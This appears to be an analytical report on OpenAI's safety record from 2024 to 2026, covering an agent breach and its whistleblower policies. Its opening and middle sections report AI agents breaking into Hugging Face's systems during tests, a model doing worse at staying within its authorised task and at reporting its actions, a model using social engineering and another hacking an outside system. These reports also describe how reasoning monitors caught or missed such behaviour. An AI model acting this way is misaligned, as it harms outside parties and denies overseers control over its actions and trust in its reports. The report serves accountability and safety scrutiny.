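OpenAI already had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is the most damaging fact for a company that had promised a scientific approach to risk, and it bears out much of what Saunders and Kokotajlo had predicted. The harm was limited, though, and OpenAI said its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

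The breach also raised the question of whether the main model had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified strong enough safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, the watchdog that made the February complaint, agreed but pointed out that the definition covers flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the attack may not have qualified. OpenAI did not answer the question, but said it was conducting a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee.

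### How openly OpenAI reported it

OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August and wrote in a summary that the incident "should never have occurred". It gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and METR called this "an excellent precedent". The two groups published their own 91-page analysis the same day. Few companies publish so much about their own failures, and most of the evidence against OpenAI here comes from documents that OpenAI released or made possible.

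OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June. As Forlini noted, OpenAI's report also omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents. The first disclosure was more favorable to the company than the later ones. In July OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but the August timeline shows that the alert that led to this discovery came three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

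### Astra: one release and one refusal

OpenAI had a more powerful model, Astra, nearly ready. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had paused the training of new models for two weeks after the breach, and it delayed Astra by several weeks. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, and said it restarted that run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place.

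On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this was its first model to reach the Critical level, able to find unknown security flaws and attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It said it had significantly strengthened the protections against misuse.

Under its 2024 rule, OpenAI would have had to bring GPT-6 Astra's risk score down to Medium before releasing it. The company can argue that the principle has not changed, since it still releases a dangerous model only after containing the danger. But more now depends on its judgement that the danger is contained. If Astra's safeguards failed, whoever got past them would have a tool for serious cyberattacks, whereas the consequences of a similar failure in a Medium model would be modest.

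The best evidence for OpenAI's claim came on 28 September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) described the decision as a delay. OpenAI had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI named the tests, admitted the result and gave up a launch, which made this example more specific than any it had offered in 2024.

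### Safer than which company?

"Safest" compares OpenAI with its rivals, which also had failures in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed an incident shortly after OpenAI did, and that the British government's AI Security Institute had caught an Anthropic model using social engineering, which means manipulating people to get around security. Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system. An independent testing company had misconfigured the test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

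Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's new restrictions in August with Anthropic's position that its most capable models would need no pause if the company followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. OpenAI was arguably the more cautious company on that occasion.

These cases cannot be used to rank the companies, because the models, tests and circumstances differed, and a company that looks hard for failures and publishes them will appear worse than one that does neither. They do show that OpenAI was not the only company to lose control of its agents. But OpenAI's agents had spent days inside another firm's systems before it noticed, so it could hardly call itself the safest without naming a measure on which it led, and it had not named one in 2024.

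### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in *The Atlantic* that he had resigned after three and a half years, and called the company's culture "broken". According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese article recounting his essay, he had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches. He left days after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, though Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) found no reported connection.

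Robinson criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and improving the safeguards when problems appear. He accepted that the company had thrived this way, but wrote that the method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one mistake cannot cause a disaster. He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience running anything of that kind.

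He also described a failure after the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI had already tightened its controls. Monitoring software raised an alarm about a model in training but did not stop the run, which somebody ended by hand two and a half hours later. In August OpenAI had said that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was in that category, the company missed that deadline by two hours.

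OpenAI responded that it was continuing to improve its safety measures. It could also have cited its decision only days earlier to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which is fair evidence against the view that the company will release whatever it builds. That decision does not address Robinson's criticism, however, because the breach and the two-and-a-half-hour delay both happened before any release. His comparison with nuclear power is imperfect, because engineers understand how reactors fail far better than anyone understands how AI models fail. Robinson seems to have recognized this, since he also called for new science to show that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before companies build much stronger ones.

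He thought the pressure for change would have to come from outside. By then, OpenAI had brought one prominent critic into its own oversight. Paul Christiano, who once led its research on making AI systems follow human intentions, had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and the Safety and Security Committee in September. Robinson quoted Christiano's warning at the time of a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future.

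## Whether staff could raise concerns safely, July 2024 to December 2026

### Complaints in Washington

OpenAI also claimed in June 2024 that employees had "avenues" for expressing concerns. The following month, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning the authorities. According to the Washington Post, they alleged that the agreements required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any government reward for doing so.

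The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the larger penalties it collects, which matters to people who may lose their careers by reporting their employer. Its rules also forbid companies from impeding such reports, so requiring staff to get consent before reporting could be unlawful even if OpenAI never enforced the requirement. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement let former staff give information to government agencies, so this charge depends on what the company's other contracts said.

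OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy covered the right to make protected disclosures, and that the company had already removed the non-disparagement terms. But OpenAI had not published the policy, so outsiders could not check what it covered. AIWI later found no public sign that the SEC had acted on the complaint.

Five senators also wrote to Altman in July. In the letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, they noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and give whistleblowers a reporting channel. They asked whether OpenAI did the same, and who received the reports made through its own channels. They also asked whether it would let government agencies test its next foundation model before release.

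Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote back that the company was committed to rigorous safety protocols. On 1 August, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to its next foundation model. He also said he wanted staff to feel comfortable raising concerns, but did not explain who would receive them.

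In their August letter, Warren and Trahan asked for details of OpenAI's whistleblower protections to judge "whether federal intervention may be necessary". Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican with a long interest in whistleblower law, asked the company how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities.

### The committee without Altman

In September 2024 OpenAI turned the Safety and Security Committee into an oversight committee of the board with the power to delay a release, and the executives on it left the committee. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who had recently become a director, chaired the committee. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were the other members. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's authority part of their agreements with the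 company.

This dealt with Fortune's May 2024 criticism that Altman was helping to oversee his own management. The committee became a more credible place to take complaints about the company's leaders, but OpenAI did not give employees a formal right to take them there directly.

### What happens to a report

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) sets out the current procedure. The company's Compliance team manages the Integrity Line and receives reports, which employees can make orally or in writing. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, and Compliance can send the reporter questions through the line without learning who they are. The next steps depend on whether the team treats the report as misconduct or as an AI safety concern.

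Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk in the workplace. After checking for conflicts of interest, OpenAI sends a credible allegation to in-house investigators. They gather documents and interview those involved to establish whether somebody broke a rule. They then discuss their findings with colleagues, such as human resources staff, and agree on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". OpenAI may tell the board's audit committee, depending on how serious the allegations are.

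An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. Compliance and experts in the subject consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that they are, or take the matter to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group that reviews the risks of each model, or to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. An employee's warning about a dangerous model, if made through the line, therefore reaches the board only if somebody in management passes it on.

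OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. A report that the company skipped a required test might therefore lead to a full investigation if Compliance thinks somebody skipped it on purpose, but only to a review otherwise. A complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI and its critics interpreted the company's rule differently, would probably have led only to a review.

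### From three pages to thirteen

OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024. AIWI's case study gives that date in one passage but April 2024 in another. The policy's version number confirms October, and April was when OpenAI opened the Integrity Line. OpenAI said it had "long had" the policy before publishing it, so employees may have been able to read it earlier.

That first version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), ran to three pages, and the January 2026 revision to 13.

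| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety reports | Violations of law or company policy | Also risks where nobody has broken a rule |
| Who oversees reports | "Dedicated functions", without naming them | Compliance |
| Objection to a launch decision | Goes to the teams responsible for the subject | Compliance reviews it with experts and may escalate it |
| Deadlines for misconduct reports | None | Acknowledgement within 2 business days, an update within 30 days |
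| Feedback to the reporter | Case by case | Notice when the case or review ends |
| Check for retaliation afterwards | None | Possible contact 30–45 days after some cases close |
| Outside authorities | Agencies that enforce laws | Also legislative bodies such as Congress |

The change for launch decisions is probably the most important for safety staff. Under the 2024 policy, an employee's objection that a model wasn't ready could have gone straight to the team that wanted to launch it. The new review gives Compliance a chance to notice that the team lacked relevant information, even if the same people still make the decision.

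The deadlines are in OpenAI's procedure for misconduct. OpenAI describes the first as an aim and allows exceptions to the second in "extenuating circumstances". It set no deadline for reviewing AI safety concerns, although a warning about an imminent launch is useless if the answer comes after the launch. The main text also no longer includes the 2024 policy's ban on staff trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

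In both versions of the policy, OpenAI told employees that they could report to government authorities, and in 2026 it added that they did not have to notify the company first. Neither version included a way to report concerns to an independent organisation, as the Right to Warn letter had requested, and the general rules of the 2026 policy still do not cover former staff.

Staff in the European Union have more protection. In an appendix on EU law, OpenAI extends the protections to former employees where the law requires it. OpenAI also acknowledges there that the law may protect someone who goes to the media in limited circumstances, such as when the company or an authority has failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. This media exception resembles the letter's fourth principle. Elsewhere, OpenAI wrote when it released the new policy, revealing trade secrets "remains prohibited"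 for current and former employees unless the law protects the disclosure.

### How the policy compares

AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy with outside specialists and sent OpenAI its criticisms. OpenAI said it was already working on a revision. AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the company had at least partly met 8 of the group's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. The group praised the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety and the new deadlines.

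The remaining gaps mostly affect employees who do not trust the people handling their report. OpenAI did not explain how independent Compliance is from the legal department, human resources and senior executives. An employee who disagrees with the outcome cannot appeal it or go directly to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI promises not to retaliate, but AIWI found no binding language that would let an employee enforce the promise beyond what the law already requires. Most American technology companies employ staff "at will", which generally lets them dismiss people without giving a reason.

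OpenAI also publishes no figures on how many reports the Integrity Line receives, how long they take or how often people suffer for making them, so outsiders can judge only its design. AIWI noted that the company might do more in practice than it had written down, but an employee deciding whether to report must rely on what OpenAI has promised.

AIWI nevertheless called the policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company. At the time, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy, while Anthropic had released one about breaches of its own safety policy. OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders criticise its rules. The ranking covers only what companies have made public, so a rival could have a better unpublished procedure, though AIWI thought this unlikely.

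The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. According to AIWI's case study, the institute's January 2026 index scored companies on whether they had clearly stated that their confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot stop staff from blowing the whistle on safety. Anthropic received 10 out of 10, and OpenAI and Google received 7. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba received 0. The scores do not measure how well any company's hotline works.

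### SB 53 and the federal bill

California law has required some of these protections since January 2026. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Developers also may not use contracts to block such reports. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and brief officers and directors every quarter. They must also tell employees about their rights.

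AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy did not mention the monthly updates, the quarterly briefings or the yearly notice to staff. A company can do all of these things without describing them in its policy, so the omission does not show that OpenAI was breaking the law.

SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger only if the danger is very large. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But SB 53 also protects an employee who reports that the company has broken the act, and large developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it. This answers part of Hilton's 2024 complaint about voluntary commitments.

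SB 53 protects fewer people than its supporters had wanted. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. The act covers staff whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who discovers a danger may not be protected. "Illusion" seems too strong for a law that protects the people closest to the risks when they report to the attorney general. OpenAI does not limit its anonymous channel to the employees covered by SB 53.

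Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. A worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not force the dispute into private arbitration. The bill would cover the safety tester in LawAI's example.

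The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the health and labour committee's chairman in support, but Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, still showed no further action in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

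By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The amendment had therefore not become law when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn.

### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI had already faced one accusation of retaliation that year. In January it fired a senior safety executive who, in the preceding weeks, had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. They stress that retaliation is hard to prove in such a case. It is also hard for a company to disprove, because employment disputes are usually confidential.

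OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang became public on 1 October, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 8 October the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied mishandling information, each giving a somewhat different account, and wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

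Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach and was working with other companies to preserve people's ability to monitor AI models. He wrote that, in his exit call, OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property, and the letter stated that he had removed sensitive details from material before passing it on. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

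Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the breach. He said on X that OpenAI had cited the way he communicated with METR but had given no details and put nothing in writing. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quoted his reply that "talking to METR" was his job.

Wang acknowledged that OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email account as the reason for firing her, but said she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that, according to the letter, she had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies had signed an open letter in July calling for such a slowdown.

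OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had dismissed the three after "a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called their conduct a breach of trust and denied that it had fired them for speaking out. It told NPR that each of them had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter, including continued work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

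The two sides may partly be describing the same events. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI objected to how they dealt with outside safety groups, and OpenAI says they mishandled information. Both can be true if OpenAI thought they had told those groups more than they should have. The public cannot tell whether they had permission without knowing what they shared and what instructions they had. Wang's explanation of why she still had access to the inbox does not establish whether or why she used it.

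OpenAI's reasons may have been true even though it refused to give specifics. Employers often keep such details private, and these might have concerned security. But if Korbak is right that the company gave him no details either, he had no fair chance to answer the charge. If OpenAI wanted its other safety staff to keep talking to METR, it also had good reason to tell them exactly what was not allowed.

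The legal position is less favourable to the three than the campaigner's view of the case in the headline of Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026). SB 53 would not normally protect a disclosure to METR, which is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. The federal bill, as Legisletter summarises it, would protect reports to Congress, the Justice Department or an employer. OpenAI's own policy also treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Safety staff who work with evaluators therefore depend heavily on what the company has authorised them to share, even when the company brought the evaluators in.

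The case provides little evidence about the Integrity Line, because neither Chan nor NPR reports that any of the three had used it. It is relevant to the broader 2024 promise that employees could express concerns, since a hotline is of limited value if safety staff become afraid to talk openly about their ordinary work. The dismissals could have made colleagues afraid to do so even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three.

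Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. Instead, OpenAI announced in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR and three other groups would place assessors inside the company. They can publish their findings independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.
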